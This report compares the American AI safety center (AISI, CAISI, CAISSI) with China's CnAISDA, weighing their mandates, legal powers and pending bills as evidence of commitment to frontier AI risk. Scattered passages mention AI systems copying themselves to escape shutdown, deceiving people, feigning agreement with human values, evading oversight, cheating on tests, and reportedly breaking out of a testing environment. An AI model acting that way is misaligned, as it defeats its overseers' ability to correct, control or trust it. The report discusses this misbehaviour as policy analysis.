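# What the US and Chinese AI safety institutes show about how seriously each government takes frontier AI risk

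## The three bodies and how they came about

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body whose job is to study or reduce risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. China followed in February 2025 with a self-described counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The American institute has changed its name twice, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and then to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

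In 2023 the US and China both signed a declaration that the most capable AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, and both have since made faster AI development a national priority. Their AI safety institutes offer some evidence of how much each government cares about that danger compared with leading in AI. The evidence is indirect, since a government may also want a safety institute to help with trade, security or diplomatic standing.

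### Frontier risk and the Bletchley Park summit

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Frontier risk is the chance of large-scale harm from them. Such harm could come through misuse, when someone uses a model to attack computer networks or to make a pathogen or a chemical weapon. It could also come through loss of control, when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or reverse. For instance, a system might copy itself to computers that its operators cannot reach, so they can no longer switch it off. A chatbot that insults customers is not an example of loss of control, because its operators can still switch it off.

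Singer, Elmgren and Guest's *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025) is the fullest account of CnAISDA's origins. The study, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents. In mid-2025 the three described the evidence for catastrophic risks as inconclusive but accumulating. They cited reports from the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI of systems that deceived people to reach a goal, feigned agreement with human values or got around oversight.

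Some AISIs concentrate on privacy, bias or AI-generated images of child abuse rather than frontier risk. When France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither government discussed whether advanced systems might be hard to control.

The first two institutes focused on frontier risk because they were announced in connection with an international summit mainly about that subject. The British government held the summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and invited China despite considerable opposition. The United States, China, the European Union and twenty-five other countries joined Britain in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether intentional or not.

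Until then, no government had an institution dedicated to the safety of AI systems. A government that wanted to know whether a particular model was dangerous had to take the developer's word or find outside experts. At the summit, Britain and the United States announced bodies that could examine models themselves. Britain planned to test models for future risks, such as a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) making it easier for a novice to launch a cyberattack.

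### One American office, three names

The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) grew out of Executive Order 14110 on AI, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, shortly before the summit. The Commerce Department put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which otherwise calibrates instruments, supplies laboratories with reference materials and develops technical standards.

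President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order within a week, as Investing News Network reported in *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The institute continued after the revocation and, in February 2025, still under its original name, entered a research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models.

The first name change came on June 3, 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AISI would become CAISI. MeriTalk, in *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, pointed out that the new name dropped the word "safety." Lutnick complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards."

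Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Investing News Network saw a sharp ideological break with the Biden years. FedScoop, which covers federal government technology, found that the body's primary role was still more or less to evaluate AI systems and serve as the companies' main point of contact in government. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, went further, welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in the group's press release, MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carson's group wanted Congress to give the center more money and authority, so he had a reason to stress continuity. These judgments are closer than they sound, because Lutnick changed the stated purpose of the work while the office stayed in NIST and kept dealing with the same companies.

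The second change began on September 29, 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Trump's stated reason was that today's systems have outgrown the old term. The Hindustan Times, which printed the order in full in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gave a different reason, a wish to improve the public image of a technology that many Americans have come to resent.

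Trump's order uses "superintelligence" to mean whatever federal law already defined as artificial intelligence, so for now CAISSI's name covers the same technologies as CAISI's did. This can mislead readers of older work on AI risk, which generally uses the word for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. The order's definition applies at least until Congress or the president adopts another, and the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose one.

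The order does not mention the center, but the center's new name followed within two weeks from the change of vocabulary that Trump ordered. The exact date is uncertain, but in all likelihood it was between September 29 and October 12, 2026. The Commerce Department's page *Super Intelligence* states that the department is updating its communications "as directed," but gives no date for any one office. NIST's general page on AI, last modified on September 30, has the new term as its title. An October 12 Reuters report, which CNA carried as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, called the center CAISSI.

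The new name puts innovation ahead of standards, and its acronym is one letter longer than the old one. Simply replacing "AI" with "SI" would have produced "Center for SI Standards and Innovation." There is little to read into the choice, because other offices were renamed too. *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office on November 13 and promised that existing programs would continue without interruption.

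All three American names refer to one office, which this report calls "the US center." Its work has continued through the name changes. The agreement with Scale AI dates from the US AISI period, but its first product, a set of chemistry test questions, came out under the name CAISSI, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The center's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, as the work of CAISI. Trump's order allows this, since it doesn't require agencies to rewrite historical documents.

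The center's place in the government has become less clear. It remains a unit of the Commerce Department, but on November 8, 2026, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cited two former officials who said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

### From Chinese scientists' concern to CnAISDA

No single decree created the Chinese body. According to Singer and colleagues, Chinese technical experts have discussed catastrophic risks from AI since at least the late 2010s. The idea entered official policy in 2021, when the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms in which it called for AI to remain under human control at all times. The binding rules of those years instead covered recommendation algorithms (2021), deepfakes (2022) and generative AI (2023), and regulators worried mainly about content that could disrupt the information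 environment that the Communist Party manages.

Chinese scientists spoke more openly about AI's larger risks in 2023. In May several of them signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October some of China's most prominent AI researchers and Western colleagues called for coordinated global action on AI safety in an open letter. A vice minister of science and technology then led a delegation of academics to Bletchley Park, where China signed the declaration and its delegates saw Britain and the United States present their new institutes.

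Some of China's leading AI experts now wanted a counterpart. Singer and colleagues call them policy entrepreneurs, meaning people outside the ministries who have good connections inside them and push an idea until officials take it up. At a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in June 2024, several Chinese panelists spoke in favor of a national institute. In July, the Party's leadership adopted the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" at a meeting known as the Third Plenum. The phrase was open to interpretation. The official explainer covered employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, while a senior official from Jiangsu Province called in the *People's Daily* for research on frontier safety and on the controllability of general-purpose models. Neither text committed China to an institute, though some observers took the plenum's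 decision as encouragement.

Several groups then appeared to compete for the role. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. A safety institute opened in Shanghai in July, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), which Zeng leads and which works for the municipality, followed in September. Websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese AISI. Rumors circulated about what form the national body would take and who would run it, but by early November experts in Beijing knew of no announcement. That month the United States convened the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes, which did not include China.

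The public answer came in Paris, at the AI Action Summit of February 10–11, 2025. CnAISDA made its debut at an official side event, with an institute of Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute as hosts. Neither of the institutes that had opened in Shanghai and Beijing the year before was on its list of members, as Stanford University's DigiChina project noted in *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025). Eight existing institutions were:

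- Tsinghua University, in Beijing, is the center of gravity, and the association's telephone number and address are both there.
- The Shanghai AI Laboratory is a research laboratory that had already done substantial work on testing AI models for safety.
- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a government-backed research center, which also tests models and had hosted the conference of June 2024.
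- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a state think tank that published a framework for AI security as early as 2018.
- The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, provides research and support services to government and industry.
- The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is Zeng Yi's home institution.
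- Peking University and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute complete the list.

CCID stands out from the other members because it had played little part in international discussions of AI policy. It coordinates more than twenty organizations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Public information doesn't establish its role, but Singer and colleagues guess that it may supply administrative support, as it does for trade associations, or represent the interests of industrial development among members mainly interested in safety.

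China formed a coalition, whereas Britain and the United States had each built a new office. Singer and colleagues argue that a coalition spared the government from picking a winner among the contenders. The contest of 2024 makes that plausible, although the two new city institutes were excluded, so some contenders did lose, at least as institutions. The example of Canada, France and India, which also spread the task over existing organizations, may have influenced the choice but cannot fully explain it, because Zeng had shown a slide with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" at the United Nations in September 2024, four months before the French and Indian announcements.

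That name is a literal translation of what CnAISDA calls itself in Chinese. The English version changes "network" to "association" and moves safety ahead of development. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and DigiChina points out that Xi Jinping regularly pairs it with development as twin aims of the state, so a body with both words in its name sounds more ordinary in Beijing than it did in Paris.

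CnAISDA's legal standing is less clear than the US center's. DigiChina found no clear indication that CnAISDA was a formal government office, although some of its members are subordinate to ministries and the state supervises all of them. Its leaders say they have the government's support. Singer and colleagues find this claim credible but could not establish CnAISDA's exact relationship with the government.

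| Name | Dates | Host | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) | November 2023 to June 2025 | NIST, Commerce Department | Government office |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 to autumn 2026 | NIST, Commerce Department | Same office |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Since autumn 2026 | NIST, Commerce Department | Same office |
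| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Since February 2025 | No single host; contact address at Tsinghua University | Coalition of eight institutions |

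## How the design of an institution can be evidence of commitment

Commitment here means that a government backs its concern about frontier risk with resources, powers or limits on its own later choices. Outsiders can't observe that concern, but they can infer the government's motives from the institutions it has built.

A feature of a safety institute is evidence of commitment only to the extent that a committed government is more likely to choose it than an uncommitted one. Suppose a tenant wants to know whether her landlord worries about fire. If the law requires smoke alarms in every rented home, careless landlords install them too, so she learns almost nothing from them. Sprinklers that the law doesn't require are better evidence, because few careless landlords would pay for them.

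### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio puts a number on that difference. It is the probability that a committed government would choose the feature, divided by the probability that an uncommitted government would:

likelihood ratio = P(feature | committed) ÷ P(feature | not committed)

The vertical bar means "given that the government is." A ratio above 1 favors commitment, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a feature with a ratio of exactly 1 is no evidence at all. To combine the ratio with an earlier belief, one states that belief as odds (the probability of commitment divided by the probability of no commitment) and multiplies:

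odds afterward = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The figures in this example are invented and are not estimates for either country. Suppose there is a 50 percent probability that a government is committed, and it then sets up a safety institute. A committed government would very likely do this, but an uncommitted one might well do it too, because an institute brings other benefits. Suppose also that the institute can't compel companies to submit their models for testing. Half of committed governments and nearly all uncommitted ones would leave it without that power.

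| What the observer learns | Probability if committed | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of commitment afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | | 50% |
| A body exists | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 58% |
| It has no power to compel tests | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 42% |

Together the two ratios come to about 0.71, and odds of 0.71 to 1 equal a probability of about 42 percent. An observer who learned both facts should be slightly less confident that the government is committed than before they heard of the institute.

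The result depends heavily on the 0.50. Many committed governments might lack the power because companies hand over their models voluntarily or a legislature refuses to grant it. If 70 percent of committed governments lacked it, the two ratios would cancel and the probability would stay at 50 percent. The result also depends on the starting probability. With the original ratios, an observer who began at 80 percent would end at about 74 percent, and one who began at 20 percent would end at about 15 percent.

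Multiplying the ratios for features that tend to occur together can also count the same evidence twice. The figures for the missing power to compel tests have to describe governments that already have an institute, because a government without one lacks the power too. Suppose the institute also has a small budget, as half of committed governments' institutes and 90 percent of uncommitted ones' would. Multiplying by that ratio, 0.56, lowers the probability of commitment to 28 percent. But an institute that can't compel tests needs fewer inspectors and lawyers, so its small budget is partly a consequence of the missing power. Among institutes without the power, perhaps 80 percent of committed governments' and 92 percent of uncommitted ones' have small budgets. The right ratio is then 0.87, which lowers the probability only to 38 percent.

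Lewis (2004) found in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* that the US Congress often gives the same agency several features that protect it from the president, such as a fixed term for its head or exemption from White House budget review. An observer who treated each feature as a separate sign of commitment might be counting a single decision several times.

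### Costly signals

Some features of an institution distinguish committed governments from uncommitted ones better than others do, and the usual explanation is that these features require a government to give up more. An insincere government can declare that it takes AI risk seriously because it gives up almost nothing by doing so. Scholars of international relations use the term "costly signal" for an act that an insincere government would be unlikely to take because it would have to give up too much.

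*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can signal commitment. They can sink costs by spending money up front, as when a state mobilizes troops in a crisis. Or they can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, as when a president makes a public threat that voters would punish him for abandoning. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces the idea of tying hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who used game theory in the 1950s to work out how the United States could credibly threaten to fight for distant interests.

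A government that sets up a safety institute spends money and scarce experts' time that it can't get back. Few people can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and those who work at the institute can't also build military systems or advise the country's companies. This spending is good evidence of concern about frontier risk only if the government gets little else in return. A government with no interest in frontier risk would still want a laboratory that also certifies products for export.

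Statutes, publication duties and independence make it harder for a government to back out of a commitment. If a statute creates the institute, a later government that wants to close it has to go back to the legislature. If the institute must publish its test results, officials can't quietly ignore a bad one. If its director serves a fixed term, they can't simply dismiss the director for reporting it. These constraints only get in a government's way when it tries to back out, so a government that intends to keep its word expects to lose little by accepting them. An uncommitted government expects to back out, so it has more reason to avoid them. Even a committed government may hesitate, because it can't be sure what it will want in ten years.

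In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, but he acknowledged that real leaders do not always fit the model. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) pointed out that most real cases mix several kinds of cost and added two to Fearon's list. Installment costs are incurred in the future whatever happens, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. Reducible costs are incurred up front, but the sender can recover them by keeping the promise.

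A safety institute's yearly budget is an installment cost, and the government may stop paying it, a weakness Quek identified in many such costs. He concluded that some installments are believable only if something else ties the sender's hands. Five years of funding guaranteed by law is therefore stronger evidence of commitment than the same sum in five annual budgets, any of which the government could have cut. The funding and the legal guarantee together can be stronger evidence than the product of their separate ratios implies, which is the reverse of the double counting described above.

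Quek also ran experiments on how people judge signals. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. The experiments did not involve safety institutes, but if the pattern carries over, a token budget for an institute would make a government's commitment little more credible than a press release alone would.

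The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, has applied all four kinds of cost to AI. In CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Imbrie, Daniels and Toner gave these examples:

- Public commitments to test AI models, policy statements and votes in international bodies can tie hands.
- Large investments in testing facilities are sunk costs, and so are licensing and registration requirements for algorithms.
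- Long-running verification of AI systems and accounting for the chips in data centers are installment costs.
- Investment in models whose workings people can understand is a reducible cost.

The examples of tied hands differ a good deal in strength. A policy statement binds a government only if somebody will punish it for breaking its word. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that American voters would punish leaders for breaking promises to foreign adversaries. Voters have more reason to enforce a promise to keep AI safe, because it is partly a promise to them, but they can do so only if they notice when the government breaks it.

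### Weakness by compromise and bodies for show

A government can care about a danger and still build a weak agency. The political scientist Terry Moe argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that politics, rather than any theory of good administration, determines how American agencies are structured. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a summary in an archive of graduate students' notes, he held that an agency's supporters usually have to bargain over its structure with opponents who want it to fail. The opponents ask for slow procedures, rights of appeal and openings for political interference. The supporters fear losing power later, so they add rigid rules to protect the agency from their successors. The resulting agency may suit nobody, and its weakness may be better evidence of how strong its opponents were than of how much its supporters cared.

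Lewis (2003), in *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design*, describes the same wish to outlast an election, which leads politicians to lock in their preferences through structures that are hard to change. In the 2004 article he tested whether such structures last. Of 423 agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997, 250 had ended by 1997. Agencies that Congress created by statute were 20 to 30 percentage points more likely to survive fifty years than those the executive branch created alone. He did not count a change of name as an ending, so by his measure renaming an office is not evidence of how durable it is.

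*Agencies by Presidential Design* (Howell and Lewis, 2002) found a similar gap in an overlapping set of agencies. Agencies created by legislation lasted 17.6 years on average, compared with 12.1 years for those created by a department head's order and 8.8 years for those created by executive order. These averages understate true lifespans because some agencies were still running when the data ended, but they show which kinds of agency were easier to undo. None of the agencies created by executive or departmental order had fixed terms for political appointees.

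A president who relies on an executive order may still be serious, because a weak body created by order may be all that a committed president can get. Howell and Lewis describe the case of the Fair Employment Practices Commission, which Franklin Roosevelt set up to fight racial discrimination in the defense industries. He gave it no power to prosecute, and its value was largely symbolic. But Congress would not have passed any civil rights law at the time, and a bill to strengthen the commission never got out of committee. The next four presidents built on it, creating agencies with increasingly strong enforcement powers.

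A government can be committed to a policy and still have little reason to insulate an agency by statute. Lewis argues that Congress insulates agencies mainly when it expects to disagree with the current president or a future one. Lawmakers who trusted every future president wouldn't need fixed terms, however much they cared about the policy. The Chinese Communist Party doesn't expect to lose power to an opposition in an election, so its leaders have less reason to bind their successors by statute. The lack of a statute is therefore weaker evidence of low commitment in China than in the United States.

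Weak institutions may also exist mainly for appearances. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organizations adopt structures their society regards as proper, whether or not those structures help with the work. A company may open a research department because modern companies have one. If the structure gets in the way of the work, managers loosen the link between them, so the organization chart changes while daily practice stays much the same. Safety institutes could spread between countries for the same reason. After Britain and the United States presented theirs at Bletchley Park, a country with a serious AI industry might be expected to have one.

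### Four rival explanations

Four motives or pressures could explain much of an institute's design even if the government cared little about frontier risk.

| Rival explanation | Design it would produce | What it would explain poorly |
|---|---|---|
| A seat at international talks | A recognizable name, prominent spokespeople, a presence at summits | Expensive testing that foreigners never hear about |
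| Industrial promotion | Standards and tests that help domestic companies to sell | Published results that cost those companies business |
| Rivalry with the other power | Tests of the rival's models, work on cyber defense and weapons | Equally hard tests of the country's own models |
| Bureaucratic compromise | A vague mandate, several hosts, few powers | Clear authority over the objections of strong ministries or companies |

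None of these explanations excludes commitment. A government may want a say in international discussions because it worries about frontier risk and thinks that only an agreement with other countries can reduce it. But diplomacy, industrial promotion and rivalry also give uncommitted governments reasons to build an institute, which pulls the likelihood ratio for its existence down toward 1. Bureaucratic compromise can leave a committed government with a weak institute, so it pulls the ratio for weakness up toward 1. Observers who consider only one of these effects will be either too cynical about a government's motives or too forgiving of its institute's failings.

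### Belief, capacity and self-binding

How seriously a government takes frontier AI risk involves three questions that can have different answers: whether it believes the risk is real, whether it can act on that belief, and whether it has bound itself to keep acting.

The best evidence that a government believes the risk is serious is that it commits scarce money and experts it had attractive other uses for. An institute's capacity depends on skilled staff, computers, access to models and the legal power to demand that access. A government binds itself through statutes, fixed terms, publication duties and anything else that makes it hard to back out. In *International Institutions*, Martin (2010) similarly distinguishes institutions that signal what a state wants from those that commit it to a course, and notes that scholars often confused the two before Fearon separated them.

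Roosevelt's commission is an example of apparent belief with little capacity. A government could also have capacity without belief. It might assemble excellent testers to study a rival's models without worrying about its own, and a successor who did worry could reassign the same people to domestic models within months. A government may also be bound by law without believing in the risk, if it inherits a statute it would never have passed.

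Self-binding matters because beliefs change. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. Standard models of costly signals treat a state's underlying aims as fixed, but new people take office and old ones change their minds. An expensive program under one president is therefore poor evidence of the next president's views. Chinese leaders tend to stay in office longer, so evidence of their beliefs may stay useful for longer, but they could still change their minds.

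### Organization charts and secrecy

The daily work of an institution's staff is better evidence of commitment than its organization chart because it is harder to fake. As Meyer and Rowan argue, an organization can adopt a name, a mission statement and a list of departments for appearance, so these features have likelihood ratios close to 1. A government that wanted only the appearance of safety work would have little reason to pay for months of difficult tests, and still less to delay a domestic company's model because of the results.

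Even costly activity doesn't prove a motive. Governments also don't design every feature of an institution with an audience in mind, and CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* makes the same point about signals in general. This partly helps outside observers, because a budget line that officials fought over in private, without considering how it would look abroad, may reveal their priorities better than a speech at a summit.

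Secrecy is a harder problem, because it affects the two countries differently. In the United States, statutes and most spending are public, but tests of whether a model helps to build a weapon can involve classified information. In China, outsiders have trouble establishing even basic facts, such as CnAISDA's exact tie to the government.

A government's silence is stronger evidence that it has no serious testing program if it would probably have published results from one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an open government with a serious program would publish some results 80 percent of the time and a secretive one 30 percent of the time, while a government without such a program has nothing to publish. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 for the open government and 0.7 for the secretive one. If the odds of a serious program were even beforehand, silence lowers the probability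 to about 17 percent for the open government and about 41 percent for the secretive one.

Comparing only published work would therefore tend to underrate China on every kind of risk, and the United States mainly on biological, chemical and cyber risks, where work is most likely to be classified. Secrecy is not itself a sign of indifference, because test results may include instructions that would help someone make a pathogen, and a government that took the danger seriously would have good reason to withhold them.

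## Mandate and legal power

### The American mission since 2023

The US AISI started with a broad mission. Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024) reported that the institute's May 2024 strategic vision had three goals: advancing the science of AI safety, spreading safe practices, and supporting the organizations that coordinate such work. NIST based these goals on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The goals didn't require the institute to work on any particular danger, but they were broad enough to allow work on any of them, including loss of control.

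Lutnick replaced them in June 2025 with a more specific list. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave CAISI six tasks:

- Develop guidelines for the security of AI systems and help industry to write voluntary standards.
- Make voluntary agreements with AI companies, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security.
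- Assess what American and adversary systems can do, how widely foreign systems are in use, and the state of international competition.
- Look for security flaws and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, such as backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to take control).
- Work out testing methods with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other parts of the government.
- Represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and ensure US dominance of international AI standards.

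The center is supposed to focus on "demonstrable risks" when it tests models for threats to national security. The statement's examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. All three are frontier risks, and Singer and colleagues note that the American and British institutes had already tested models for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities.

None of the six tasks mentions safety or loss of control. The closest is the search for "covert, malicious behavior," but that applies only to adversaries' systems. An American model could also deceive its operators without foreign sabotage, and no task specifically covers that.

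The center may still study risks that the list omits, because the words "such as" leave it open, and the center has published research on AI agents that cheat on tests. Loss of control has also become easier to call demonstrable. In July 2026, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that one of the country's most advanced AI systems had just broken out of its developer's testing environment (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

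Four months later, the center's mission was still worded almost exactly as in June 2025. The NIST page for CAISSI replaces "AI" with "SI" and refers to "NIST staff" where the 2025 text named a particular NIST laboratory. It lists the same three risks. This is only weak evidence of indifference to loss of control, because the person who updated the page may have had instructions to change only the vocabulary.

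The mission as a whole is better evidence. Three of its six tasks concern foreign systems, foreign regulators or international competition, as one would expect from a government that wants to stay ahead of China. Such a government would also want to know whether a model helps terrorists make a pathogen, so the testing task is consistent with both rivalry and a sincere worry about misuse. The mission leaves out loss of control, a risk that rivalry gives a government little reason to study in its own companies' models.

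### The six points of the Paris initiative

CnAISDA's nearest equivalent to a mandate is the initiative on international cooperation that it presented at its launch in Paris. Singer and colleagues reprinted the text in English and Chinese. In brief, it proposes:

1. **A global framework.** The United Nations would be the central place for consultation, while safety institutes lead discussion of common risks. Countries would keep track of the most advanced systems and be able to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models.
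2. **Cooperation against misuse.** Countries would work together against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organized criminals.
3. **Prevention of substantial risks.** Scientists and governments would agree on risks and red lines, and set early warning thresholds for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans." Countries would also invest more in safety research.
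4. **Transparency.** Research institutions, companies and governments would share information about safety standards, regulation and technology.
5. **Technical safeguards.** Governments would support international research networks and expert panels that identify and assess risks.
6. **Help for developing countries.** Countries that lead in AI would help others with infrastructure, safety testing and governance.

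The call for early warning thresholds goes beyond anything in the American mission. Such a threshold is a test result, fixed in advance, that should trigger a warning. For example, governments might agree that a developer must alert them if a model copies itself to an outside computer without help. The initiative doesn't specify any thresholds, who would measure them, or what would happen after a warning.

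The Chinese version is vaguer on this point. It calls for early warning about systems that may bring catastrophic or existential risks but doesn't mention thresholds. Without a threshold set in advance, someone has to judge each case, which gives a government more room to decide that a warning isn't necessary. The difference may just be a translator's choice. Elsewhere the Chinese version is slightly firmer, stating that the international community should have the means to contain dangerous models.

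Neither version uses the phrase "loss of control," but both call for AI that is "controllable," and existential risk would include the worst cases of lost control. The stated mandate of China's body therefore covers graver dangers than that of the American one.

But the initiative assigns CnAISDA no tasks, such as testing a model or writing a report, and sets it no deadlines. Most of its proposals are addressed to governments, companies and scientists around the world. By contrast, an American official could check whether the center had carried out its six tasks.

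A call for other countries to act requires little of China, and a wish to take part in international talks would explain most of the initiative. It explains the reference to existential risk less well. France and India had left loss of control out of their announcements, so China could have taken part in Paris without raising the subject. It most likely did so because several of CnAISDA's leading figures had warned about such risks for years. The wording is therefore good evidence of what these experts believe. It also shows that the government was willing to let them express this concern on China's behalf, but not that the government shares it.

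### What each body can compel

Neither body can compel a company to do anything. The American center lacks that power partly because Congress has never passed a statute founding it. NIST established the center at President Biden's direction, to help the Commerce Department with its duties under his executive order. The center outlasted the order because the department itself had created it. Congress has since funded the center but has not given it any powers.

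An office of this kind is easy to change. Lutnick renamed this one and changed its mission in a single press statement, without needing a vote in Congress. In Howell and Lewis's data, such offices also tended to end sooner than agencies created by legislation.

The center tests companies' unreleased models only under voluntary agreements. Companies can legally refuse to cooperate, and the center can't demand a model, inspect a laboratory or block a release. If it found a model dangerous, it could warn the company and other agencies but would have to rely on others to act.

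Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on their training and safety test results. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, ran the reporting program rather than the institute. The requirement ended when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

This history makes it harder to blame Congress alone for the center's weakness. Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct industry for national defense, so a president can compel some disclosure without new legislation. Trump's administration has chosen not to, and his order of June 2, 2026 lets developers decide whether to give the government early access to their models. The order also states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory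 AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Trump would have had no reason to include that statement if he wanted to bind companies and only Congress was preventing him.

CnAISDA has no known power over developers either. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. The commitments were presented again in July 2025 under CnAISDA's name, and DeepSeek was not among the signatories, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The commentary, which draws largely on the Carnegie study, describes CnAISDA as more of an "engagement platform" than the supervision system the Third Plenum called for.

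The lack of power means something different in China, because Chinese ministries already regulate AI services with binding rules, so the government has less need for a safety institute that can compel companies. CnAISDA's weakness is good evidence that Beijing did not create it to police Chinese developers, but it shows little about whether Beijing wants anyone to police them for frontier risk.

### Bills to put the center into law

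Several bills would give the US center a basis in statute, but none had become law by the start of December 2026. They will lapse on January 3, 2027, when a new Congress begins, unless both chambers pass them first.

A bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has advanced the furthest. The House science committee approved it unanimously on June 25, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), the American Institute of Physics, which tracks science legislation, listed no further action as of mid-November.

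As drafted before the committee vote, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would keep the center inside NIST and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The center could run classified tests as well as unclassified ones, and the bill would add radiological and nuclear threats to its list of dangers. Its director could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. Companies would still take part voluntarily, and the bill expressly denies the director any regulatory, rule-making or enforcement authority. It would authorize $20 million a year. The director could exchange information with similar institutes abroad, except those in countries that US law treats as foreign adversaries. These include China, so the bill would rule out exchanges with CnAISDA.

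The bill would somewhat limit the government's discretion over the center. A Commerce Secretary could no longer close it or rewrite its duties alone, and would have to report to Congress every year on the center's budget and goals. But the law would expire after five years. The director would have no fixed term and would be allowed, but not required, to publish test results.

One of the bill's strictest limits protects companies by barring federal, state and local governments from regulating a developer's related activities using information the developer gave the center. If a company handed over a model and internal test results showing that the model can help a novice make a nerve agent, a regulator could not use that information against the company. Companies that cooperate voluntarily would share less if they expected regulators to see the results, which is a practical reason for the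 rule. Still, the rule would limit what future governments could do about a danger, whereas a commitment to reducing frontier risk would mean obliging them to do more.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a much broader discussion draft on June 4, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would formally establish the center and prevent states from regulating AI model development for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that the center would write voluntary guidance and study and mitigate national security risks. Its budget would be $300 million over three years, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

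The center would also gain some influence over companies under audit provisions that Roll Call described and that appear to come from this draft. Large developers would have to hire independent auditors licensed through the center. The auditors would check twice a year whether a developer met the bill's safety requirements and send the center their findings. Violations could cost a developer up to $1 million a day. The center still couldn't block a model, but it would decide who was qualified to inspect one, and companies could no longer avoid scrutiny by declining to cooperate. The dangers developers would have to manage include a model getting around oversight while the company uses it internally, which is a form of loss of control.

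In late November, Obernolte still hoped to pass the draft before the new Congress, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026). He had little time left because the Democrats had won both chambers in that month's elections.

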